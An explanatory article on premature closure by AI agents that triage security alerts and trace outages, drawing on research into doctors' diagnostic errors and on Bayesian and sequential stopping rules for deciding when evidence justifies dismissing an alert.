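# Premature closure when AI systems triage anomalies and incidents

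## What premature closure means, and what triage agents do

Premature closure means accepting an explanation, or closing a case, before the evidence justifies it, given the harm that a mistake or further delay would cause. The term comes from medicine, where researchers have studied the failure longest. The AI agents that companies now use to sort security alerts and trace the causes of outages also fail this way. An agent here is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action (usually a search) and reads the result until it gives a verdict.

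In an invented example, a detector at an insurance company raises an alert at 02:10 on a weeknight because a database server is sending an unusual amount of data to an address outside the company. An agent looks up the account behind the transfer and finds that it runs the nightly backup. Backups are large, they run at night, and this company keeps them in outside storage, so the agent records "scheduled backup" and closes the alert. But that night's backup had finished at 01:35, and an intruder with the backup account's password was copying the customer records. One more search, of the addresses the account had sent data to over the past month, would have shown that this address was new.

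The agent's findings were all true, but an intruder with that password would have appeared under the same account and might well have chosen the same hour. Theft and backup were still rival explanations, meaning causes compatible with the evidence at that moment. Backup was more likely because backups, unlike thefts, happen every night. The closure was premature because an easy search could have distinguished the two, and a mistake could have let a thief take the customer records. Decision theory can express this trade-off between the effort of searching and the harm of a mistake as a formula.

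On this definition, whether a closure was premature does not depend on whether the diagnosis was correct. If the transfer had really been a backup, the agent would have been right by luck after the same single lookup. A diagnosis is *grounded* if it is correct and supported by the evidence the agent examined. This definition of premature closure is also looser than some medical ones. The *Cognitive Errors Taxonomy* (2023) from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, describes premature closure as accepting a diagnosis "before it has been fully verified". Hardly any security alerts are fully verified, and most do not need to be.

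### Neighboring errors

Several other errors resemble premature closure and often accompany it. Anchoring means giving the first explanation too much weight when later evidence arrives. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, defines premature closure as diagnosing on incomplete information and anchoring as failing to reconsider when information conflicts. At the insurance company, an anchored agent would search past addresses, see that the address was new, and attribute it to a change of storage provider. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care; a scoping review* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025) gives the example of a clinician who mistakes a tear in the aorta for a heart attack and then cannot use the conflicting findings to correct the diagnosis.

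Search satisficing means ending the search after one plausible finding. Suppose the agent does discover the stolen password, reports it and stops, although the intruder has also created a second account. The agent's finding is correct, but it has missed part of the intrusion. Confirmation bias means the agent looks only where it expects to find support for its favored explanation, for instance in the backup schedule and the backup software's settings. It can run a dozen searches this way and learn almost nothing, so a long investigation isn't necessarily careful.

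Not everyone considers premature closure a bias on the same level as these. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, a randomized experiment, treats it as a consequence of physicians' confidence in an early, biased hypothesis. That view suits the study of agents fairly well, because an agent's transcript shows exactly where it stopped searching and what it had seen by then, but researchers have to infer why it stopped.

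An agent can also make an honest error without closing an alert prematurely. Suppose the intruder had copied the records into the company's own backup storage, at the usual hour and in the usual volume. The agent confirms that the address, time and size all match, and closes the alert. It is wrong, but the closure was reasonable. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* allows for such cases in medicine by distinguishing no-fault errors from cognitive biases, system errors and gaps in knowledge. If the log never recorded the deciding fact, the mistake is closer to a system error, and investigating longer would not have helped. But if the agent could see that the log was missing and dismissed the alert anyway, that is still premature closure.

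### Where alerts come from, and why most are benign

An alert is a notice from an automatic detector that something may be wrong. In larger organizations, security alerts go to a security operations center (SOC), a team that watches the organization's systems for attacks. Its role is to limit the damage from attacks that get past preventive controls, according to *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

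The center's main tool is usually a SIEM (security information and event management system). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains that a SIEM collects logs from across the network in one place, applies rules and filters to them, and raises an alert when something matches. Analysts can also search these logs, which matters most for an agent because nearly everything it can learn about an alert comes from such searches. Alerts also come from other sources. In Crowley's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 86% of the security staff surveyed said that alerts from security software on laptops and servers trigger a response from their team, 78% named automated SIEM alerts, and 77% named reports from users.

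Triage is the first decision on an alert, which is either dismissed as benign, usually with no further review, or escalated to a human or a deeper investigation. The vast majority of alerts should be dismissed. The best count comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues, which draws on about 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing center between 2018 and 2022. Analysts there faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of the alerts had any connection to a successful attack.

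The rest included many accurate alerts. Yang and colleagues classed 49% as *benign triggers*, in which the rule matched what it was meant to match but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may correctly flag an outdated version of Java on a machine that the organization keeps to run an old program. Benign triggers make triage hard to automate with fixed rules, because the alert is accurate and only local knowledge shows that the activity is harmless. At least another 27% came from attacks that failed. These figures describe one research network that is unusually open to outside connections, and they leave out alerts from individual machines, so the proportions will differ elsewhere. An absence of alerts also does not show that there was no attack, since network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

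Outages produce a different kind of alert. A computer system's telemetry consists of logs (messages from programs), metrics (measurements such as memory use) and traces (the path of a request from one service to the next). Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, generated alerts from all three. For instance, a metric triggered an alert when it was more than three standard deviations from its mean. If readings followed a normal distribution, about 0.27% would exceed that threshold by chance, so a system that read 1,000 metrics once a minute would raise nearly 3,900 false alerts a day.

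Root cause analysis starts once something is clearly wrong. It traces the failure from its symptoms back to the original fault, which is difficult because the two can be far apart. Suppose a shop's checkout page times out because the payment service is slow, the payment service is slow because it is waiting for a database, and the database is waiting because its disk is full. The loudest alerts come from the checkout page. An agent that blames the checkout software has found a real failure but stopped three steps short of its cause. Riddell and colleagues therefore required their agents to produce a ranked list of hypotheses, each with the faulty component, the type of fault and the path by which the trouble spread.

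### The agent's loop

Surveys show wide use of AI in this work but provide less information about agents in particular. Of Crowley's 444 respondents, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% outside one. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 77% of organizations use AI for cybersecurity, with 46% citing intrusion and anomaly response. Neither survey's figures distinguish agents that close alerts from chatbots that explain them. The Hacker News (2026), drawing on the SOC-CMM 2026 survey of security operations centers, reports that use of AI agents grew 118% in a year, but this figure doesn't show how many centers use them.

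Most such agents work in a loop of alert, query, result, explanation, verdict and action. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) presents a small agent whose parts are easy to inspect, and which could close an investigation too early at any stage.

The loop begins with the alert. In the experiment, the alert's text was only "Suspicious behaviour", and the agent also received an overview of the logs that listed the number of events, the detection rules that had fired most and the busiest addresses. Real alerts often contain more, and a descriptive title can supply an explanation before the agent has looked at anything. The agent may then reach a verdict without searching the logs, or search them only as a formality. The logs in the experiment covered only 30 minutes, 25 before the alert and 5 after. A narrow window is a sensible way to save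 time, but at the insurance company it would have excluded the month of past transfers that revealed the theft.

Next, a language model acting as investigator chose up to four prepared searches, could add one of its own, and always ran a keyword search through the unstructured logs. Its instructions described four kinds of behavior to look for: repeated login failures and similar password abuse, attempts to exploit public-facing software, planted files, and scanning. Someone who logs in once with a stolen but valid password fits none of these well. The model's own query could catch such a login, but only if the model identified the possibility. After this step, the agent could not reach an explanation that none of its queries could reveal.

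The most misleading search result is an empty one. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), which tested five agent designs on replayed company logs, notes that an empty result shows only that a particular search found nothing. A search for the wrong username or the wrong hour also returns nothing, but the agents often treated empty results as support for dismissal.

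The agent now forms an explanation. In the design of Eilertsen and colleagues, a second call to the model summarizes everything so far, and a third call gives the verdict from that summary alone. This keeps the final prompt short, but if the summary leaves out a rival explanation or a detail that doesn't fit, such as an unfamiliar address, it is not available for the verdict. The premature closure then happens at the summary step, and someone who reads only the final justification would miss it.

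The agent could give four verdicts: malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation. Only the last led to another round of investigation. An investigator's stopping rule is the condition under which it stops gathering evidence and gives a verdict. Here, the agent stopped when the model judged that it had enough evidence or when it reached a hard limit of two rounds. Eilertsen and colleagues set the limit to keep the experiment simple. Such a limit ends the search regardless of the evidence, which does little harm if the agent can then answer "uncertain" but a good deal if it has to choose between malicious and benign.

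The last step is the action, which may be a dismissal, an escalation or a mitigation. A mitigation, such as cutting a connection or undoing a software release, limits harm whether or not anyone knows the cause. An action can close a case that the verdict left open. For example, if a restart brings the checkout page back, there is no longer any pressure to find the full disk that caused the failure, at least until the page fails again.

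### Why the two errors are unequal

In triage, a "positive" is an alert that the agent escalates and a "negative" is one that it dismisses, which gives four outcomes.

| | The alert comes from a real attack | The alert is benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent escalates** | True positive | False positive: an analyst loses time |
| **Agent dismisses** | False negative: the attack goes on | True negative |

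These terms can be confusing because analysts also apply them to the detector, for which every alert is a positive and a harmless one is a false positive. Studies also draw the line between real and benign alerts differently. Yang and colleagues reserve "true attack" for a successful compromise, while most of the attack alerts in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues came from the scanning that preceded a compromise. Dismissing an alert about a failed scan could count as correct by Yang's standard but as a miss by Tsegai's.

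A false positive is a brief nuisance, because an analyst opens the alert, sees that it is harmless and moves on, perhaps after telling whoever maintains the agent. But as Tsegai and colleagues note, a closed alert may receive no further review, so a false negative can let an attack proceed undetected, and the agent's owners may learn of the mistake only from the damage. Dismissal should therefore require at least as much evidence as escalation.

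Escalating everything does not solve the problem. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organizations nearly half go uninvestigated. An escalated alert that joins such a queue may get no more attention than a dismissed one. Human analysts are already under pressure to dismiss alerts. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns, in Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead*, that judging analysts by how quickly they close tickets pushes them to do this instead of investigating. An organization that judges its agent by the same measure should expect a similar effect.

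Two rates together track both kinds of error. The false-negative rate is the share of real attacks that the agent dismisses, and the investigation load is the share of all alerts that it sends to analysts. Suppose 10,000 alerts include 10 real attacks, and an agent escalates 6 of those attacks along with 194 benign alerts. Its investigation load is 2% and its false-negative rate is 40%, even though 98% of its verdicts are correct and 99.96% of the alerts it closes are harmless.

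### Stopping too late

The opposite failure is stalling, which means continuing to investigate, or repeating steps, when further search no longer justifies the delay. Attackers can act within minutes. In one break-in that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, the intruder connected to a badly configured database server at 03:42, was downloading files onto it by 03:44, and then used it to scan at least 250 other machines. If the agent at the insurance company had run the decisive search, seen the new address, and then gone on to check the holiday calendar and the backup software's release notes, customer records would have kept flowing out while it did so. During an outage, stalling leaves customers unable to check out for longer.

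The right time to stop therefore depends on what the next search could change and what happens while it runs. An agent can also close prematurely and search too long in the same case, for example by settling on "scheduled backup" at the first lookup and spending the next twenty searches confirming it.

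## What research on doctors' diagnostic errors found

Research on premature closure often starts from Graber, Franklin and Gordon's *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), which analyzed 100 misdiagnoses involving internists, doctors who treat illness in adults, mostly without surgery. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospitals' quality-assurance work and voluntary reports. Ninety cases involved an injury, and 33 of those patients died.

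For each case, the researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and classified the factors behind the error as no-fault, system-related (such as poor communication or inefficient procedures) or cognitive (in the doctor's own thinking). Seven cases involved only no-fault factors. The other 93 had 548 system-related or cognitive factors, almost six per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the errors and system-related factors to 65%. According to *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, 28% of the errors were purely cognitive and 19% purely system-related, which leaves 46% with both kinds of factor.

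Most of the cognitive errors were errors of synthesis, in which doctors had the findings but put them together badly. The most common cause was premature closure, which Graber and colleagues defined as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Gaps in knowledge were uncommon. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) gives a figure of around 3%.

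These figures cover only errors, which limits what they can show about causes. If doctors stopped considering alternatives early in 60% of all their diagnoses, and this did no harm, premature closure would still appear in 60% of the errors. Researchers would have to examine correct diagnoses in the same way to find out whether stopping early makes a diagnosis more likely to be wrong.

### Judging a diagnosis after the outcome

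Graber and colleagues also knew, as they read each record, that the diagnosis had been wrong. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) measured how much such knowledge affects a reviewer. They gave 37 physicians eight case workups and a list of cognitive biases, and asked which biases were present in each case. The outcome implied that the diagnosis was correct in half the cases and wrong in the other half. According to a summary of the study on a patient-safety site, the cases were ambiguous and the reviewers belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine. The reviewers therefore probably knew more about diagnostic error than most doctors.

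The reviewers reported an average of 1.75 biases when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied an error. Their agreement on which biases were present was close to chance. Scores for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This casts doubt on any ranking of biases that comes from reviewing known errors. Premature closure's rank is especially doubtful, because almost any wrong diagnosis looks afterwards like one the doctor accepted too soon. The doctors in the 2005 cases may still have reasoned badly. Three researchers who share a set of definitions and can interview the people involved may also agree with each other more than 37 physicians answering a web survey.

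Asking doctors about their own mistakes has the same problem. Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, asked 130 physicians to recall their most memorable error and choose the biases involved from a list of ten. The physicians chose premature closure in 58.5% of cases and anchoring in 60.0%. They named 3.08 biases per error on average, close to the number Zwaan's reviewers saw when they believed a diagnosis was wrong. They would presumably have named more from a longer list. Awanzo and Thompson counted 28 different biases in 16 articles on critical care.

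In *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) had 88 students in Munich each diagnose eight simulated patients who were short of breath. The software logged which test results each student opened, and the students explained every diagnosis in writing. The students got 304 of 704 diagnoses wrong. Braun and colleagues attributed 10% of these errors to premature closure and about 40% to inadequate knowledge or skills, such as being unable to read an X-ray.

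The logs showed what the students had missed. In one case, only an ultrasound scan of the heart could reveal the inflammation causing the symptoms, and 19 of the 28 wrong diagnoses came from students who had skipped an important piece of evidence. Students might skip a test because they don't know it detects the disease, don't see why it matters for this patient, or have stopped considering the disease. Only the last is premature closure, and Braun and colleagues needed the written explanations to tell these reasons apart. They too classified only the wrong diagnoses, so hindsight could still have affected their judgments.

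### A misleading clue, early or late

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues deliberately induced diagnostic errors by adding misleading clues to written cases. Fifty-eight fourth-year students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 cases. Each case had one version with a misleading clue at the beginning, one with the clue at the end, and one without it. Every student saw four cases in each version and no case twice.

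One patient was a 45-year-old man with pain in the upper abdomen. He had drunk heavily, his liver felt irregular, and he had spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, all of which fit the correct diagnosis, cirrhosis. He had also had surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, and a student who focused on that might conclude that the cancer had returned. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software timed each one. Two experts scored every diagnosis as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0).

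| Misleading clue | Mean accuracy | Wrong diagnoses that matched the clue, as a share of cases | Reading time, seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |

The students' accuracy was significantly lower with the misleading clue, whether it came early or late, than without it. The difference between early and late clues was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that an early clue lowers accuracy more.

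The study's more original measurement is reading time. Students read significantly faster with an early clue than with none, by 0.054 seconds per word, or about eight seconds over a 150-word case. A late clue had no significant effect. Al Essa and colleagues interpret the faster reading as premature closure, in which students accepted the diagnosis the clue suggested and put less effort into the rest of the case. They acknowledge that confirmation bias could have the same effect, if students skimmed the later screens for evidence supporting that diagnosis.

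The instructions may have encouraged this. Students were told to imagine a busy emergency room and to "Try to work as quickly as possible; the first impression is often correct." They were also told that accuracy should not suffer, but Al Essa and colleagues accept that the advice could have amplified the effect. Accuracy was also only 0.27 without any clue, so many students probably didn't know the diseases well enough to diagnose them under any conditions, and may have had no alternative diagnoses to consider.

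Norman (2026) objects in *The stories the data can tell*, a reply in the same journal, that the lower accuracy may not reflect bias. The experimenters know that the clue is misleading, but to the student it is another finding, and findings ought to change a diagnosis. For example, cirrhosis might be four times as probable as a return of the cancer before the student learns of a past operation for prostate cancer. If that operation is eight times as common among patients whose cancer has returned as among patients with cirrhosis, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, multiplies the odds of cancer by eight, making it twice as probable as cirrhosis. A flawless reasoner would name cancer and be wrong about this patient. Norman reports that an AI model of a Bayesian diagnosis confirmed the argument on the cirrhosis case.

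The argument is right about accuracy, but it doesn't explain the reading times. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so a Bayesian who reads the whole case reaches the same probabilities wherever the clue appears. The rule gives no reason to read faster after an early clue. Because paying attention takes effort, skimming could be sensible once the rest of the case is unlikely to change the diagnosis. That would excuse the students only if their early confidence was justified, and the experiment did not measure confidence.

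Norman's argument also concerns only the direction in which the students moved, not how far. A student can be right to take the cancer more seriously and still overreact. Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, found signs of such overreaction in 55 residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training. Some case descriptions included additional findings that are typical of a disease but do not help to distinguish it from the alternatives. A Bayesian would ignore these findings, but adding them multiplied the odds that a resident would diagnose the disease by 2.83.

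The reading-time result may not hold for more experienced people. Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, gave 68 Dutch residents six cases, half of them with an early misleading clue. The residents spent significantly more time on the cases with the clue and were less confident in their diagnoses. They seem to have noticed that something didn't fit. The two studies' results may differ because of the residents' training or because Al Essa and colleagues hurried their participants, but in either case fast reading is not a dependable sign that a doctor has been misled.

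### Faulty process or missing knowledge

The conflicting results contribute to a long dispute about why doctors misdiagnose. One view is that errors come from the reasoning process, when quick, intuitive judgment produces a biased answer and slower analysis fails to correct it. If so, doctors should make more errors when they hurry and fewer when they slow down, experience should do little to prevent errors, and teaching doctors to recognize biases should help. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* supports this view and criticizes the lack of teaching on clinical reasoning. In a survey of 95 US medical schools, 57% of the internal medicine programs had no sessions on key topics in the subject.

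The rival view is that doctors make diagnostic errors because they lack the relevant knowledge or can't recall it. Norman (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, argues that this causes errors in both fast and slow thinking. If so, better-informed doctors should resist a misleading clue without taking longer to decide. General advice to be careful should achieve little, but teaching doctors specific facts about the diseases in question should help.

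Mamede and colleagues compared these predictions in a 2020 experiment with 62 residents. The residents first judged suggested diagnoses for a set of cases that included inflammatory bowel disease. They then diagnosed new cases, some of which resembled the earlier ones but had a different cause, such as celiac disease. Finally, they took a rapid quiz on the findings that distinguish the look-alike diseases. In the four look-alike cases, the half who did better on the quiz wrongly repeated an earlier diagnosis 0.35 times on average, compared with 0.97 times for the other half. Both groups took about 80 seconds per case.

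The 2024 experiment had a similar result. Residents who knew the distinguishing findings were misled less often by an early clue, although they took no longer and were no more confident than the others. In both experiments the groups differed in what they already knew, so some other quality, such as general ability, could explain the results. But Mamede and colleagues also cite one of their earlier trials, in which teaching doctors more about the diseases made them less susceptible to bias. Other differences between the doctors are less likely to explain that result.

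Braun and colleagues suggest that hospital records may conceal ignorance, which could reconcile this finding with the 3% that Graber and colleagues attributed to gaps in knowledge. If a doctor doesn't know that a disease can cause a certain symptom, the chart will show that the doctor settled on another diagnosis and stopped looking, which looks just like premature closure. Reviewers of the literature still disagree. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, describe premature closure and related biases as more frequent causes of error than gaps in knowledge, whereas *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the two as comparably frequent.

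The two explanations overlap, since doctors can only keep considering rival diagnoses that they know about. The experiments are fairly good evidence that knowledge is the easier of the two to improve, but they tested trainees on written cases, and nobody has shown the same with real patients.

### Which remedies helped

Teaching doctors about biases has the weakest record. In two trials, teaching medical students in emergency departments to recognize specific biases did not reduce their errors on written test cases. A workshop for family medicine residents improved neither their recognition of biases nor their diagnoses. At least one result is positive. Chua, Seth and Banerjee reported in *Debiasing anchoring bias in the context of telemedicine* that a combination of techniques reduced anchoring among 72 medical students, but they compared scores before and after the training, and practice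 alone can improve a second score.

A checklist's effect on accuracy seems to depend on its content. One trial compared a list of general questions about biased thinking with a list of 25 diagnoses that could explain the case. Only the list of diagnoses significantly improved accuracy. The knowledge view predicts this, because the list of diagnoses supplies explanations the doctor might not have thought of, and questions about bias don't.

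A diagnostic time-out is a pause in which the doctor reconsiders the diagnosis before acting on it. More time alone does little to improve accuracy. In several experiments, doctors told to be thorough were no more accurate than doctors told to hurry. In another, residents could return to any case and tended to pick the ones they had got wrong, but they changed their diagnosis in only 8% of those. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a similar trial with students, in which reflecting and revising brought minimal gains.

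Structured reflection has done better, probably because it directs the doctor back to the evidence. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes a procedure in which the doctor gives an initial diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the findings that would be expected with it but are absent. The doctor then does the same for each alternative before choosing.

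In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede and colleagues tested the method on residents whom recent cases had primed to make mistakes. Reflection raised the mean score from 2.03 to 2.31 among first-year residents and from 1.55 to 2.03 among second-years, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*. In an editorial, Steven Pauker and John Wong of Tufts Medical Center objected that the researchers had not considered the extra time reflection takes. Another of Mamede's experiments found that deliberate analysis helped residents with complex cases but made medical students worse at them. The emergency medicine review notes that even the residents' benefit could have come from the additional time.

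Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) reported the clearest failure of guided reflection in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*. They had earlier reviewed interventions to improve diagnosis and found guided reflection the most consistently successful. In the 2018 study, they divided 186 students into three groups and gave them all the same four cases. The control group wrote down its first impression, while the other two groups used a reflection table to list either two or six alternative diagnoses. Final accuracy was 47% in the control group, 42% with two alternatives and 41% with six.

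The students who reflected often failed to choose the right diagnosis even when they had thought of it. It was among their diagnoses in 70% of cases when they had to give two alternatives, and in 72% when they had to give six. They changed their first diagnosis in 70 cases, correcting 30 errors and replacing 40 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The exercise was also slow, with up to 15 minutes allowed per case, and asking for six alternatives instead of two did not improve accuracy.

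So reflection has mostly helped people who know enough to weigh the alternatives and face a case hard enough to need it. *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* fits this pattern, as its title indicates. None of these trials shows whether the benefit justifies the time taken from other patients.

### What carries over to machines

The same hindsight problem affects reviews of AI agents. A reviewer who knew that the transfer at the insurance company was a theft would judge the agent's single lookup far more harshly than one who believed it was a backup. Reviewers should therefore assess an agent's investigation before they learn the outcome, and they should include dismissals that turned out to be correct. Otherwise they will count premature closures only when the agent's conclusion was wrong.

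Martínez and Martínez recommend that researchers record which tests doctors request and in what order, because someone testing a diagnosis requests different tests from someone seeking support for it. An agent's log already contains this record. The experiment by Al Essa and colleagues is also easy to adapt to agents, since a tester can move a misleading clue within an alert while keeping the evidence the same. If the verdict changes with the clue's position, Norman's defense does not apply, because the order of the evidence should not affect the verdict when that order carries no information.

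The trials of remedies suggest what to try with agents, though they can't show that it will work. The list of diagnoses helped doctors but the teaching about biases did not, so an agent may benefit more from a specific instruction, such as that an unfamiliar destination address separates theft from backup, than from a general warning about premature closure. The results for students in Lambe's trial are a reason to check whether an agent uses the alternatives it lists, since it could list "stolen password" and still close the alert as a backup.

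A language model may respond to a warning differently from a medical student, and researchers can test models on clinical cases directly rather than guess from human results. There is no reason to expect the same percentages, because fatigue and limited working memory affect doctors in ways that have no close equivalent in software. Seconds per word is also a poor measure for a model that receives a whole search result at once. A better measure for an agent would be how many searches it makes after its first explanation, and how many of those could have proved that explanation wrong. A model can also reflect faster than a doctor, writing out the case for and against three explanations in seconds, but an intruder can keep copying files while it runs further searches.

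Misleading clues also arise differently in medicine and incident triage. Researchers planted the misleading clues in the medical experiments, but in ordinary practice a patient's history usually misleads a doctor by accident. An intruder can deliberately use the backup account at the usual backup time to look innocent. A clue that is reliable on most nights may then be weak evidence during an attack, and an agent that has learned only from ordinary nights will give it too much weight.

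## How much evidence justifies closing a case

How much a clue should change an investigator's confidence depends on how often it appears under each explanation. Suppose the insurance company's backup account is used for every backup and in half of all thefts from the database server. An agent that finds this account was used for a transfer should halve its odds that the transfer was a theft rather than a backup. That factor of one half is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the finding under theft divided by its probability under backup.

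Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If 5% of a certain kind of alert come from attacks, the odds of attack are 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526. These are the prior odds, before the agent has searched for anything. Bayes' rule updates them with each finding:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A finding that is equally probable under both explanations has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds. The size of the transfer may be such a finding, since thieves also copy whole databases.

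### The escalation threshold

The odds alone don't tell an agent what to do. Let E be the cost of a needless escalation, M the cost of a missed attack and p the probability of attack. Dismissing the alert has an expected loss of pM, because the company loses M only if the attack is real. Escalating has an expected loss of (1 − p)E. The agent should therefore escalate when pM is greater than (1 − p)E, and dividing both sides by (1 − p)M gives the rule in terms of odds:

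escalate if p/(1 − p) > E/M

If a missed attack does 50 times as much harm as a needless escalation (E = 1, M = 50), the threshold is odds of 0.02, a probability of just under 2%. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, derive the same rule for doctors, with the harm of treating a healthy patient as E and the benefit of treating a sick one as M.

An M of 50 is low for the theft of customer records. If M were 10,000, the threshold odds would be 0.0001, about the average rate of successful attacks among the alerts that Yang and colleagues counted.

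People who set such thresholds by intuition can end up far from the calculated value. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of how probable tuberculosis should be before a doctor treats it without further tests. Calculations from the expected benefits and harms gave about 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. Part of the gap may come from regret, since doctors seem to feel worse about a death their treatment caused than about one it could have prevented. In one study, adding regret and cost to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. An agent that learns from analysts' past verdicts will learn their threshold too, so its owners need to choose E and M themselves.

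### Three empty searches

Suppose 5% of 10,000 alerts are attacks, and a search comes back empty for 60% of attacks and 95% of benign alerts. The other 5% of benign alerts produce a hit that looks suspicious. Each empty search has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. The table shows the alerts for which every search so far has come back empty, assuming the searches are independent.

| Empty searches | Attacks left | Benign alerts left | Odds of attack | Cost of dismissing them all | Cost of escalating them all |
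|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 9,500 | 0.0526 | 25,000 | 9,500 |
| 1 | 300 | 9,025 | 0.0332 | 15,000 | 9,025 |
| 2 | 180 | 8,574 | 0.0210 | 9,000 | 8,574 |
| 3 | 108 | 8,145 | 0.0133 | 5,400 | 8,145 |

Dismissal becomes the better of the two actions only after the third empty search, which brings the odds below 0.02. Tsegai and colleagues saw agents treat empty results as support for dismissal. Empty results do support it, but in this example a single one is weak evidence.

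Even justified dismissals let some attacks through. An agent that escalates an alert on any hit and dismisses it after three empty searches misses 108 of the 500 attacks, a false-negative rate of 21.6%. At these costs, this policy is still better than sending all 10,000 alerts to analysts.

### Searches that share a blind spot

The odds fall this quickly only if each search has an independent chance of catching the attack. Suppose instead that all three searches read the same log, and that half of all attacks leave no trace in it. For those attacks, a search comes back empty 95% of the time, just as it does for a benign alert. For the other half, it comes back empty 25% of the time. The average is still 60%, so the first empty search again lowers the odds to 0.0332. But most of the attacks it missed left no trace in the log, so a second empty search lowers the odds only to 0.0281 and a third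 to 0.0268.

More searches of this log cannot bring the odds below 0.0263, half their starting value, because they can rule out only the half of attacks that are visible in it, so no number of them justifies dismissal. One search of a different log, with the original likelihood ratio and a different blind spot, would lower the odds from 0.0268 to 0.0169.

Medical testing has the same problem. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* states that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends following up with a different test where one is available, because repeating the same test under the same conditions may not give a truly independent observation.

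A shared blind spot probably prolonged the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Each of its two flight recorders carried an acoustic beacon. Ships listened for the beacons for 31 days and heard nothing, and sonar searches in 2009 and 2010 also failed. French investigators then asked a team of statisticians to map the wreck's likely locations. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) explains how the team decided how much the silence should count as evidence.

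The team analysing the search for Air France Flight 447 gave each of the plane's two beacons an 80% chance of having survived the crash, and the sensors a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of detecting at least one. If the beacons were so close together that they survived or failed as a pair, the chance was only 72%. Silence would then multiply the odds that the wreck was in a searched area by 0.28 instead of 0.08. The team chose a figure between the two, but it still had doubts about the beacons, so it also drew a map that assumed both were dead. Searchers found the wreck after a week in 2011, in a high-probability part of that second map and well inside the area the ships had covered. Investigators recovered a beacon that gave no signal even on a full battery. As *Discussion of "Search for the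 Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out, a team that had ruled out the searched area would not have found the wreck.

### Wald's two boundaries

A fixed number of searches is a poor stopping rule because some alerts need one search and others need ten. In *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Coleman retells how the US Navy faced a similar problem during the Second World War. A captain complained that comparing two shell designs over a fixed number of firings was wasteful, because an experienced officer could often see the answer much earlier. The statisticians Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis couldn't solve the problem, so they took it to Abraham Wald.

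The solution, which Wald (1945) published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, is to multiply the likelihood ratios as the observations arrive and stop when the product crosses one of two boundaries. If α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and β the acceptable rate of misses, the boundaries are approximately:

- upper boundary, where the agent escalates: (1 − β)/α
- lower boundary, where it dismisses: β/(1 − α)

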